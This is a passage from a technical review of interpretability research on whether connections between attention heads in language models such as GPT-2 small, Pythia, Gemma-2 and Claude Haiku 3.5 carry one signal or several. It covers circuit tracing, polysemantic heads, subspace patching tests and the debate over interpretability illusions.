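Another hint comes from a circuit in Gemma-2 2B for a prompt about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The embedding of "Dallas" sends signals in at least two directions, which respond to slightly different uses of the word. Franco and colleagues don't say whether the same head receives both signals.

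Counting singular directions would still not be the same as counting signal types, because a model's signals may not line up with those directions. Some models, such as Pythia and Gemma-2, rotate queries and keys according to position. For these models, ACC++ applies the rotation to the stream vectors before projecting them, so that it can use one QK matrix per head. This removes the obstacle that Merullo and colleagues described, but the same content can then fall on different singular directions at different positions. An edge may therefore appear to switch signals just because the sentence got longer.

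### Labelling the signals automatically

To find out what the signals represent, Franco and colleagues had language models describe them. They took all the signals from 100 IOI prompts, which came to 13,406 in GPT-2 small, 15,316 in Pythia-160M and 22,223 in Gemma-2 2B. For each signal, they found the direction on the other side of the QK matrix that it matches most strongly. They then searched 10,000 sequences of ordinary text for the 40 pairs of tokens that score highest on the two directions together.

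A version of DeepSeek-R1 read these 40 examples and wrote a short description. Another model, Gemma 3 27B, then judged whether the description fitted each of 40 examples, half from the top of the list and half random. Franco and colleagues called a signal interpretable if Gemma found that the description fitted significantly more of the top examples than of the random ones, after correcting for the number of signals tested. By this standard, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

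In GPT-2 small, the judge's median recall was 0.85 and its median precision was 0.68, which suggests that a typical description fitted about 17 of the 20 top examples but also about 8 of the 20 random ones. In Gemma-2 2B, a typical description fitted about 16 of the top examples and 12 of the random ones. Descriptions this broad can beat chance without identifying a signal type very precisely. Franco and colleagues treat the labels as suggestive.

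The labels are also unlikely to show when an edge carries several signals. The model was instructed to choose the single best interpretation, so it would label only one property of a signal that combined two, or give a vague label that covered both. The search for examples has a similar weakness, because it mixes the positive and negative sides of a direction, which can have different meanings.

### Different signals for different name orders

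The 3,000 IOI prompts covered 15 sentence templates and both orders of the two names, with 100 prompts for each combination. Franco and colleagues traced a circuit for every prompt the model answered correctly, then grouped the circuits by how many edge–direction combinations they shared.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups, one for each name order, and the wording of the sentence made little difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed many smaller groups that mostly followed the wording. In Gemma-2 2B, the circuits tended somewhat to separate by name order, but many of the groups matched neither name order nor wording.

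To see how the groups differed in GPT-2 small, Franco and colleagues took the most typical circuit from each group and summed the signals reaching each head's query. For the Name Mover L9H9, the two totals had a negative cosine similarity, so they pointed in partly opposite directions. The totals for its keys had a cosine similarity of about zero.

One of the two typical prompts is "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", where the subject's name comes first. Four heads write a signal at "Kelly" labeled "second item in a parallel pair". The S-Inhibition head L8H6 writes a matching signal at "to", and L9H9 then attends to "Kelly". In the other typical prompt, "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the answer, "Justin", comes first. Here the labels describe more general signals, about tokens that complete a sequence or repeat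 an earlier element.

These results could mean that the edges into L9H9 carry different signal types for different name orders, but a single signal type that changes its value could also produce the negative similarity. If the signals on these edges only reversed, like the L8H10 direction that Merullo and colleagues tested, the edges would still carry only the position of the repeated name.

A reversal can't fully explain why the groups separate. The grouping records whether an edge uses a direction but ignores the sign, so a signal that ACC++ selected for both name orders would look the same in both groups even if it reversed. Because the groups are clearly separate, they must differ in some of their edges or directions. Listing the directions on the edge from L8H6 to L9H9 in each group, with their signs, would show whether this edge uses different directions or the same directions with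 different values.

The circuits also contain signals about whether a token is a proper noun. In both typical prompts, five MLPs (0, 1, 2, 7 and 8) mark the correct name as a proper noun, and "to" carries a matching signal, which increases the attention that L9H9 pays to the name. So in the prompt with Jack and Kelly, L9H9 uses at least two types of signal, but the diagram shows them coming from different writers, which would be compatible with one type per edge. However, the diagrams are simplified. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the labels and Claude helped select the most prominent paths, so a weaker second signal from one of the writers could easily be missing.

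Among the other heads in GPT-2 small, L5H9 receives nearly the same signals for both name orders. The query signals that reach L3H2 in one typical circuit closely match those that reach L4H7 in the other, so the model seems to send similar information to different heads depending on the prompt.

In Pythia-160M, the circuits for different wordings may be more alike than the grouping suggests. Franco and colleagues compared a prompt about two people "working at" a place with one about two people "commuting to" a place, and found that the same heads mostly received the same signals. The main difference was that L4H5, which attends to the repeated name in both prompts, also attends to the repeated "to" in the second. Part of the sensitivity to wording could come from the rotation by position, because different templates put the names at different distances from the start.

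### The same components in four languages

Comparing languages is a stronger test, because nearly all the words change while the task stays the same. Franco and colleagues wrote 800 IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, using four sentence templates and both name orders. They traced the prompts in Gemma-2 2B and the multilingual model mGPT. In both models, the circuits for all four languages shared most of their heads and MLPs.

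The signals were less consistent. In mGPT, the circuits grouped first by name order and then by language within each name order. This suggests that some signals are shared by all the languages and others are specific to one. In Gemma-2 2B, the circuits grouped by language but not by name order.

An edge that carried one signal in English and another in French would carry several signals over the full set of prompts, but the results don't establish that any edge does this. The comparison of components shows that the languages share nodes, while the grouping uses combinations of edge and direction. Two languages could therefore use the same heads but connect them differently, and each edge might still carry one type of signal. To tell the two possibilities apart, an investigator would need to check whether the edges that appear in both languages use the same directions in each.

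Franco and colleagues also compared the circuits with standard measures of how closely the languages are related. Languages that were closer in syntax or ancestry had more similar circuits, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.88 in mGPT and 0.80 and 0.84 in Gemma-2 2B. However, four languages make only six pairs, and the four other distance measures showed no significant correlation in Gemma-2 2B.

The similarity may also reflect the grammar of these sentences. For example, one of the French prompts uses the two-word verb "a donné" where the Spanish and Portuguese versions have "dio" and "deu". A signal that depends on sentence structure would then look as if it depended on language. Varying the sentence structure within each language would help separate the two.

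### Where a head attends and what it copies

ACC++ explains why a head attends to a token, so it covers Q- and K-composition but not V-composition. It therefore leaves out an important part of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues found that the position signal reaches the S-Inhibition heads mainly through their values. ACC++ can show why L8H6 attends to the second "John" and which of its output directions affects L9H9. But it doesn't trace how the position information that L8H6 copies got to that token, so it can't assign a signal type to the edge that delivered it.

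On the translation prompt "Mary gave me a book and a card ...", Gemma-2 2B gives "carte" a probability of 99%. Without the English sentence, the probability is about 8%. Franco and colleagues found two attention heads, L18H6 and L19H1, that attend from "une" to "card" and together supply about 19% of the total contribution to the logit for "carte". These heads don't appear in the circuit for the model's second most likely prediction, "lettre".

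The trace shows why these heads attend to "card", but not whether they copy the English word, its meaning or the French translation. Those would be three different signal types. Later MLPs contribute more to the logit than the two heads do, so the translation could happen there.

ACC++ also doesn't trace signals back through MLPs. In the prompt about Dallas, MLP 17 writes a signal at the last token that makes L18H5 look for geographical associations and attend to "Dallas". ACC++ can label the edge from MLP 17 to L18H5, but it doesn't identify which earlier components caused MLP 17 to write that signal. To assign types to the remaining edges, an investigator would have to vary the values separately, for example by path patching from counterfactual prompts, and test the inputs to each MLP in the same way.

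## What attention heads with several functions imply for their edges

Researchers have studied what individual attention heads do more thoroughly than what passes between them. Many heads seem to be polysemantic (they have several unrelated functions) rather than monosemantic (they have only one). The edges from a polysemantic head don't necessarily carry several signals, and those from a monosemantic head don't necessarily carry only one.

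If a head writes two signals and each downstream component uses only one, the head has two functions but each of its edges carries one signal. A single function can also involve several signals. On IOI prompts, the S-Inhibition heads in GPT-2 small have one function, which is to steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name, but as a group they send both a position signal and a token signal.

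Most studies of polysemantic heads collect examples from a wide range of text, so they can show that a head sends different signals on different inputs, but not that it combines them on the same input.

### A survey of every head in GPT-2 small

The best-known estimate of how many heads are polysemantic comes from Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large set of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Kissane and colleagues trained one for each layer of GPT-2 small, on the outputs of all 12 heads joined into one vector of 768 numbers. Each feature's direction therefore has 12 slices of 64 numbers, one per head. They measured head $k$'s share of feature $i$ by the length of its slice:

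$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\|d_{i,k}\|}{\sum_j \|d_{i,j}\|}$$

For each of the model's 144 heads, they inspected by hand the ten features in which that head had the largest share. They found that all ten features were closely related in 14 heads, and concluded that the other 130, or about 90%, perform at least two different tasks.

This figure depends heavily on human judgement. A head did not count as monosemantic if even one feature out of ten was odd, and about 20% of the features in a random sample had no clear interpretation. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some monosemantic heads because the pattern was too abstract to see in ten features. In their abstract they write "at least 90%", which is stronger than this evidence supports.

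The autoencoder's features suggested that one head, L10H2, copies digits, as in "Image 2/8" followed later by "Image 5/8", and completes the random-looking strings at the end of some web addresses. To check this without the autoencoder, the researchers wrote a set of prompts for each task and removed each head in layer 10 in turn. Removing L10H2 increased the model's error most on both sets.

The two tasks occur in different text, so this is evidence that the head sends different signals for different inputs. It doesn't show which component reads the head's output, but there are few candidates because only one layer comes after layer 10. If L10H2 directly raises the scores of digits and address fragments, its edge to the output matrix carries both signals over a mixed set of prompts. If it acts through layer 11, a different component there could read each signal.

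The autoencoders also give a rough idea of how often a head uses several features at once. In every layer, an average of 21 or fewer features were active on each token. That averages fewer than two for each of the layer's 12 heads, so a head with ten features probably uses most of them at different times. But the autoencoders are trained to use few features, so the true number of simultaneous signals could be higher.

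### The position signal and the word "and"

Kissane and colleagues also used their autoencoders to investigate what the position signal in the IOI circuit represents, a question Wang and colleagues had left open.

In layer 5, which contains two of the induction heads, three features notably affected the logit difference. All three seemed to respond to a repeated token whose earlier copy came just before or just after "and". This suggested the circuit marks the repeated name by its relation to "and", rather than by its absolute position or its distance from the second copy.

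Two patching experiments supported this. Both replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second copy of the subject's name. The first took the replacements from prompts with different names and extra text at the start and between the two copies, but with the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, on a scale where setting the outputs to zero counts as 0%. The second took them from prompts that differed only in using "alongside" instead of "and", and the model kept 43%.

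So the signal depends on the word "and", not just on whether a name comes first or second. Zeroing the outputs also removes the information that the name is a repeat, which the "alongside" prompts preserve, so the 43% that remained need not be positional. Most of the 89% of variance attributed to the position signal in the six-way experiment therefore probably comes from a signal about a neighbouring word.

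### Three functions in one head of Claude Haiku 3.5

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, describe a clearer case of a polysemantic head in a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. HeadVis is a tool for examining a head's attention and outputs across many texts. Luger and colleagues used it on an early-layer head that they already knew helped to calculate the width of a line of text, and found three functions:

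- From a newline, the head attends to the previous newline, which helps the model calculate the width of the line between them.
- The tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776". The head attends from the second to the first.
- The tokenizer also splits long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the head again attends from the later piece to the earlier one.

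To check whether these differences also existed inside the head, they collected its queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs where it wrote most strongly. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The three functions formed separate clusters in the queries, the keys and the outputs.

Luger and colleagues use such clusters to form hypotheses, since the directions with the most variation need not be the ones that affect attention. The number of signal types is also open to interpretation. Joining a year and joining a word could both count as sending "the earlier piece of this word", which would give the head two signal types instead of three. Digits and letters have very different embeddings, so the two cases could form separate clusters even if they share a signal type.

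Either way, this is evidence of different signals for different inputs. Each function applies to a different kind of current token (a newline, a number or part of a word), so the head would not normally perform two of them at the same position. Different components could also read the different outputs. For example, a component that determines where to break lines needs the width, while one that computes the meaning of "interpretability" needs the joined word. Luger and colleagues did not trace which components read the head's output.

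They also point out that a head, unlike a neuron, can be polysemantic without superposition, because it can write the output of each function in a different direction, and later components can tell these directions apart using that head's output alone. They have not determined whether the line-width head does this.

The case also shows that a label can easily be too broad. When Luger and colleagues tried each year from 1000 to 1999 in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, although it had seemed to handle the whole range.

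### The same heads in two tasks

Another way to find heads with several uses is to compare the circuits for different tasks. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick did this in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), a year before their paper *Talking Heads*. They compared the circuits for IOI and a task called Colored Objects in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. A Colored Objects prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them.

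The top 2% of heads at each stage of each circuit came to 32 heads, 25 of which (78%) appeared in both circuits. In both tasks, early heads detect a repeated word, and mover heads near the end copy the answer. The circuits differ mainly in the middle. The IOI circuit has three inhibition heads, which indicate what to avoid, and a negative mover head. The Colored Objects circuit instead has three "content gatherer" heads, which indicate what to look for.

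Two circuits can therefore share most of their heads and still have different edges. The heads that detect repeats send their output mainly to the inhibition heads in one task and to the content gatherers in the other. They may send the same type of signal in both tasks, since both depend on finding a repeated word.

The inhibition heads were also active on Colored Objects prompts, but they spread their attention over all the colours, and replacing their outputs slightly improved the model's logit difference. When Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick adjusted four heads so that this part of the circuit worked as it does on IOI prompts, GPT-2 medium's accuracy at choosing the right colour rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the mover heads responded as expected from the IOI circuit. So the edges from the inhibition heads to the mover heads can carry the same "avoid this" signal for colours as for names,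 although in normal operation the signal was too noisy to help.

Like the comparison of languages in Gemma-2 2B and mGPT, this study compares different inputs and doesn't test for several signals at once. The two tasks were chosen because they seemed likely to need similar steps, so the 78% overlap may not be typical. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that, in models including Gemma 2 2B, MLPs made up the vast majority of the components shared by the circuits for two tasks. With one of its two attribution methods, the shared components were only 11–31% of all the components in either circuit.

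Circuits with different edges can also share a mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared the circuits Pythia models use to copy inputs from different frequency bands. The edges differed between bands, but in Pythia-1b the circuits for all bands shared a core that included every induction head. Finding a new edge for a new kind of input is therefore weak evidence of a new signal.

### Several directions inside a Name Mover

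To find out whether one head uses several signals on the same prompt, an investigator can look at directions within it. *Beyond Components*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, did this for GPT-2 small by learning which singular directions the model needs for a task. Each direction in each head and MLP gets a mask value $m$ between 0 and 1. In the OV matrices and MLPs, a value of 1 keeps the direction's normal activation, and a value of 0 replaces it with its activation on a corrupted prompt. In the QK matrices, a value of 0 simply removes the direction. Training chooses the masks that minimise

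$$\text{KL}\bigl(p \,\|\, p_m\bigr) + \lambda \sum_n m_n$$

The first term measures how far the masked model's predictions $p_m$ are from the original predictions $p$. The second penalises every direction the masks keep, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

For IOI, the masks removed about 91% of the directions, and accuracy fell from 79% to 70%. For the greater-than task, they removed about 95%, but the exact-match score was only 0.33, so the remaining directions do not reproduce the model's behaviour closely.

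The study then looked closely at L9H6, one of the three Name Movers, and interpreted three of the directions with high mask values:

| Direction | Apparent function | Typical activations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | marks the first token of the prompt | at least 20 times larger on the first token than on later ones |
| 7 | separates names from actions | 3.5 on names, −4.4 on action words |
| 28 | marks names, especially first mentions | 5.2 on the first "Kevin", 2.1 on the second |

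All three directions vary within a single IOI sentence, so this result is relevant to whether an edge can carry several signals at once. A name at the start of a sentence, for example, could activate all three at the same token.

It is less clear that there are three signal types. Names have high activations on both direction 7 and direction 28, so the two directions could be parts of one signal meaning "this is a name". The difference between first and later mentions suggests that direction 28 carries additional information, but to test this, an investigator would have to vary the number of mentions while keeping the name the same. The study also states that it has not established the causal role of each direction. Showing that an edge from L9H6 carries several signals would require changing one direction at a time and measuring how a particular downstream component responds.

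### One function that needs several signals

GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5 that may play different roles, although they seem redundant at first. Kissane and colleagues guessed from the heads' features that L5H5 matches the current token to an earlier copy, while L5H1 matches the last two or more tokens. After "A B C … A B", for example, L5H1 would attend to "C" because both "A" and "B" match.

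They tested this on repeated sequences of random tokens by measuring how much attention each head paid to the token that should come next. When the match grew from one token to two or more, L5H1's attention rose from below 0.3 to above 0.7. L5H5's attention was already about 0.7 after a single matching token. They then replaced the earlier of the two matching tokens in the current context in examples from ordinary text, so that only one still matched. L5H1's average attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while L5H5's was still 0.43.

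L5H1 therefore has one function that depends on two properties, the identities of the last two tokens. Their effects aren't additive, because matching one token has almost no effect without the other. Path patching from the previous-token head L4H11 to L5H1, with prompts that change each token separately, would show whether that edge carries both identities or only one.

A head may also need different signals for attending and for copying, as in the induction circuit that Gibson and colleagues traced. Luger and colleagues found another example in a Claude Haiku 3.5 head that helps with rhyme. In one poem, it attends from "gleam" to the newline after "dream". Features for the vowel sound drive its attention, but the feature it copies represents the newline. If the input to this head were drawn as a single line, that line would carry both sound and token identity, even though the head's function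 is just a looser form of induction.

Another head in the same model selects answers to multiple-choice questions. On general text, it copies other content that the model has marked as relevant, such as sentiment labels and details from a dialogue. Its queries, keys and outputs form one continuous cloud instead of clusters, and Luger and colleagues' best guess is that it has a single function.

The features that mark these kinds of content are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them close together. A writer could therefore send several distinct markers that affect this head in almost the same way. By the definition of a signal used here, an edge into the head's keys would carry one type of signal, "relevant content", even if the writer's output contains many. The outgoing edges are harder to label because the head could copy an answer letter in one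 prompt and a sentiment in another.

Luger and colleagues also traced one K-composition edge into a head that tends to attend between places that don't belong together. In a text about Zambia, an earlier head attended from the word "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and wrote features for Zambia at "a". The later head's keys read these features, and the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced this attention from 0.87 to 0.08. The natural label for this edge is "associated country". However, the experiment changed only the query, so it doesn't rule out that the earlier head also wrote other signals that the later head uses.

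### One function spread over several heads

A function can also be split between heads. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* by training a replacement for each attention layer, called Lorsa, to match the original layer's output as closely as possible. In Pythia-160M, Lorsa replaces the 12 heads in a layer with about 6,000 small units. Each unit writes along a single direction, and only the 64 most active units contribute to the output at each token.

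To see where each unit came from, He and colleagues divided its output among the original heads and counted how many heads it took to account for 90% of it. About half of the units needed one head, a quarter needed two, an eighth needed three, and an eighth needed more than three. The paper's main text gives the share of units spread over several heads as about 25%, lower than the half found here, which would fit if it counted only units that needed at least three heads. These counts also depend on the 90% threshold, since a unit that gets 85% of its output from one head counts as spread over at least two.

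He and colleagues take this as evidence of attention superposition, in which a layer's heads together implement more functions than there are heads. They also cite a constructed example in which two heads implement five functions. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* proposes that such sharing can arise because some patterns require a nonlinear function of several earlier tokens.

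Simple redundancy can also spread a unit over several heads. In Pythia-160M, one Lorsa unit performs induction for the word "you", and its output comes almost equally from heads L5H0 and L5H7. Both are ordinary induction heads, so the unit may just be a function that two heads perform in parallel. Luger and colleagues suspect that attention superposition occurs in real language models, but they know of no confirmed example. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports that most of the components that make up the query and key weights extend over every head in a layer, which can also suggest sharing.

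When a function is spread over two heads, two edges carry parts of one signal, though each edge could still carry only that signal. Interference becomes a concern only if the same heads also send other signals to the same downstream component in overlapping directions.

Counting units, like counting directions, does not show how many signal types there are. Because each unit can write along only one direction, Lorsa splits induction into many units, including one for "ve" and another for last names, even though they all send token identity. In Llama-3.1-8B, three units identify the first number in "36+62=". One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, a second to last digits from 4 to 6, and a third to last digits from 6 to 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions, so the three units together carry one signal, the first number.

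Researchers have so far learned little from Lorsa about the edges themselves. He et al. tried to find Q- and K-composition between units in different layers, but their early attempts failed.

### Separate signals that share heads

In language models, nobody knows the full list of signals in advance, so it is difficult to tell whether a confusing head combines several functions or has one that nobody has recognised. Artificial data avoid this problem. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences generated by five hidden processes, or factors. At each step, three of the factors each produce one of three symbols, and the other two each produce one of four. The model receives a single token that stands for one of the 432 possible combinations.

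To predict the next token, the model must track its beliefs about each factor. Representing every combination of hidden states jointly would take 242 dimensions, while representing the factors separately takes 10. When the factors were independent, about 10 dimensions came to account for 95% of the variance in the trained model's activations, and each factor had its own subspace, perpendicular to the others. Larger models with room for all 242 dimensions gave similar results.

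*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a 2026 ICML paper, finds that each factor need not have its own attention heads. In transformers trained on this kind of data, some heads specialise in one factor, some combine with other heads to update one factor, and some contribute to several factors. Which pattern appears depends on the data, the number of heads and the course of training.

The reason is that the task determines only the total that all the heads write about a factor. Suppose there are two earlier tokens and two heads. Head A gives them attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and head B gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The first factor needs weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the second needs 0.3 and 0.7. Neither head matches either factor, but both factors get the right weights if the OV matrices copy them with these strengths:

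| | Strength in head A | Strength in head B | Combined weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First factor | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| Second factor | 1/6 | 5/6 | 0.3 and 0.7 |

Two specialised heads, one for each factor, would produce exactly the same total. The paper's measure, effective subspace attention, combines the attention patterns with what the heads copy in order to recover these totals. In the simplified example, the effective attention from position $i$ to position $j$ for factor $n$ is

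$$E^{(n)}_{ij} = \sum_h c^{h}_{n} A^{h}_{ij}$$

where $A^h_{ij}$ is head $h$'s attention weight and $c^h_n$ is the strength with which it copies the factor.

This result bears directly on whether an edge can carry several signals at once, unlike the survey of GPT-2 small or the line-width head. Head A writes information about both factors at every position, in perpendicular directions. Predicting the next token requires every factor, so if the output matrix reads head A directly, that edge carries two separable signals on the same input. A later head that reads only one factor's subspace would receive a single signal from head A.

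Perpendicular subspaces in the residual stream therefore don't show that each edge carries one signal. In a model like this, testing head A alone would reveal two signals, neither with the weights the task requires. Testing both heads together as one writer would recover the correct weights for each factor, but it would not show what each head contributes.

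## Checking that separated signals are distinct and used

Suppose the earlier steps suggest that an edge carries two signals, A and B, and identify a subspace (a set of directions) for each in the writer's output. For example, on the edge from the S-Inhibition head L8H6 to the Name Mover L9H9 in GPT-2 small, A might be the position of the repeated name and B its identity. The investigator still has to check that the two subspaces carry different signals and that L9H9 uses both.

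### Changing one signal at a time

Let $y$ be the output of L8H6 on the original prompt and $y'$ its output on a source prompt where the repeated name has a different position and a different identity. If $P_A$ is the projection onto A's subspace, then

$$y_A = y + P_A\,(y' - y)$$

is the original output with only A's part replaced. The test has five steps, with path patching confining every change to the one edge:

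1. Give L9H9 the whole output of L8H6 from a prompt that changes only position, then from one that changes only the name. The resulting changes in L9H9's attention scores are the predicted effects of A and B.
2. Replace only A's part of the output, using the source prompt that differs in both properties. The effect should match the prediction for A.
3. Do the same for B.
4. Replace both parts. The effect should equal the sum of the separate effects, and also the effect of replacing the whole output.
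5. Repeat with random subspaces that have the same number of dimensions, scaling each change to the same length as the real one.

The source prompt in steps 2 and 3 needs to differ in both A and B. If it differed only in A, these steps would not reveal whether A's subspace also contains information about B.

| Conclusion | Change A's part | Change B's part | Change both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separable signals | A's predicted effect only | B's predicted effect only | The sum of the two |
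| One mixed signal | Some of both effects | Some of both effects | Often not the sum, because the subspaces overlap |
| B present but unused | A's predicted effect | No more than a random subspace | Same as A alone |
| Redundancy | Little effect | Little effect | Large effect |

With the keys and the layer normalisation divisor held fixed, L9H9's scores are a linear function of L8H6's output. The effects of two perpendicular subspaces on those scores therefore always add, so finding that they add in step 4 is weak evidence. The comparison with the whole output is more informative, because a gap would suggest another signal or an interaction. Redundancy can appear only after a nonlinear step such as the softmax. For example, if either signal alone is enough to give "Mary" 99% of the attention, removing one of them barely changes that.

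A fair comparison uses random subspaces of the 64 dimensions that L8H6 writes to, because L9H9 may respond more strongly to anything in those dimensions than to a random direction in the full residual stream.

Two separate signals can look mixed because of how they are projected. For example, position and identity might lie along directions 60 degrees apart, each with a value of 1 or −1. Reversing identity alone would then change the projection onto the position direction by 1, half as much as reversing position would. Patching along that direction would shift the position signal halfway, even though position had not changed. Overlapping directions don't by themselves show that the signals interfere, so the investigator should measure position along a direction perpendicular to identity and repeat the test before calling the signal mixed.

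The search for subspaces can itself introduce errors. Across the tasks in the MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues found that directions learned with distributed alignment search located variables best, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than single neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a later competition based on MIB, reports that methods with nonlinear functions improved results substantially, so a linear subspace may miss part of a signal. But a more flexible search can also find more patches that work for the wrong reason.

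### A patch that works through a dormant path

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described how this can happen, using a tiny network that copies its input. For an input $x$, the network computes three hidden values and then an output:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad \text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

The first hidden value varies with the input but is disconnected, because the output doesn't depend on it. The second is dormant because it is always zero, although changing it could change the output. Only the third carries information from the input to the output.

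Now take an original input of 1 and a source input of 5, and patch along the direction halfway between the first two hidden values. The source's projection onto this direction exceeds the original's by $4/\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds 2 to each of the two values:

$$(1,\ 0,\ 1) \;\rightarrow\; (3,\ 2,\ 1), \qquad \text{output} = 2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$$

Patching either value alone has no effect, because the output doesn't depend on the first and the second is zero for both inputs. Patching both together gives exactly the output that the source input would have given, because the difference between the inputs along the disconnected direction activates the dormant one. This makes the network appear to store its input along the combined direction.

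Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the S-Inhibition heads and the Name Movers, but Wang and colleagues had found it contributes little to the IOI task. The MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons and writes to 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activity cannot affect anything later. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find one direction for name position in this hidden activity and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then patched in activity from prompts with the names in the other order. A fall of more than 100% in the table means that the model scored the wrong name higher on average.

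| What they patched at END | Fall in logit difference | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The MLP's entire hidden activity | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without the part the Name Movers cannot read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The entire residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

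Removing the disconnected part of the MLP direction eliminates most of the direction's effect, and replacing the MLP's entire activity slightly helps the right answer. The residual stream direction passes both checks. The S-Inhibition heads write to it, and it has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the Name Movers' attention is most sensitive.

These results came from test prompts with new names and templates, so overfitting doesn't explain them. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices. They expect most MLPs between two communicating components to contain such directions, whether or not the model uses the MLP for the task.

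The same problem could arise on a single edge. L8H6 might have one direction that varies with position but barely affects L9H9, and another that affects L9H9 strongly but normally stays constant. A learned patch could combine these two directions.

Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, which carries all the information passed to later layers at that position, and checking more than the final answer. Their own checks suggest also removing the disconnected part of the direction, patching the whole component for comparison, and measuring how much each part of the direction varies on ordinary prompts.

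### The dispute over whether this is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard the patches as discoveries about how networks represent information.

Wu and colleagues mainly argue that the test for an illusion can reject a direction that everyone accepts. In the copying network, the third hidden value obviously stores the input. But part of that direction is still disconnected from the output, because raising $h_3$ by 2 while lowering $h_2$ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. When they removed this part and patched along what remained, the output rose from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

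This figure depends on the length of the vector used for patching. Removing the disconnected part of the direction leaves a shorter vector, which Wu and colleagues used without rescaling. Patching normally uses a vector of length one, and rescaling to that length gives an output of 5, the full effect. Rescaling therefore removes the apparent illusion in this network, although Wu and colleagues expected it to make the illusion larger. But the supposedly illusory direction also passes the rescaled test. Both directions point the same way once the disconnected part is removed, so the test can't distinguish them in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial here, because rotating the hidden layer would swap the roles of the two directions.

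The IOI case doesn't depend on the toy network, and the two groups agree on the measurements. Wu and colleagues also found that a direction in the MLP reversed only 4% of answers, compared with 70% for one in the residual stream. They interpret the 4% as a failure to find anything. They also object to measuring the percentage fall in the logit difference, because it falls by about 50% when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, even though the model's answer stays the same. But GPT-2 small starts from an average logit difference of about 3.5, so a fall of 46.7% is substantial.

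Counting reversed answers has the opposite weakness, because it misses signals that contribute to the answer without deciding it. Wu and colleagues could not reverse any answers using a direction in a single head of layer 8, and they reversed fewer than 20% using L8H6 and L8H10 together. Yet other experiments show that these heads carry information about position. This is another reason to measure a single edge by the change in the reader's attention scores.

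Replacing the MLP's entire activity with its values on the other prompt did not move the answer toward the wrong name, so the MLP direction isn't evidence that the MLP normally sends a position signal to the Name Movers. Two signals inside the MLP might have cancelled each other, but Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because the effect also appears with random weights. On a single edge, the comparison with the writer's whole output in step 4 guards against the same mistake.

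### Information that can be decoded but isn't used

Instead of patching, an investigator might train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict a property from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that any later component uses it.

*Detection Without Suppression* (2026) tracked performance on the IOI task during training. Across 15 training runs from two model families, accuracy at choosing between the two names fell below the chance level of 50% before recovering. During this dip in Pythia-160M, a probe detected with 99% accuracy whether the name at S2 was a repeat, but the model chose the right name only 41% of the time.

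A probe on the randomly initialised network already reached about 89%, so most of the probe's success on the trained network doesn't reflect anything the network learned.

Patching gives better evidence. During the dip, replacing the activation at S2 with one from a prompt without a repeated name raised the logit difference by 0.94. After the model recovered, the same kind of patch lowered it by 4.13. Information at S2 therefore first worked against the right answer and later supported it.

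To test more carefully whether the model had the duplication signal all along and initially used it the wrong way round, Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, also patched in random vectors of the same length. The table gives Pythia-160M's average logit difference at the checkpoint with the lowest accuracy and at the end of training.

| Activation at S2 | Lowest accuracy | End of training |
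|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | −0.753 | 3.790 |
| From a prompt without a repeated name | 0.200 | −0.333 |
| Random vector of the same length | 0.167 | −0.336 |

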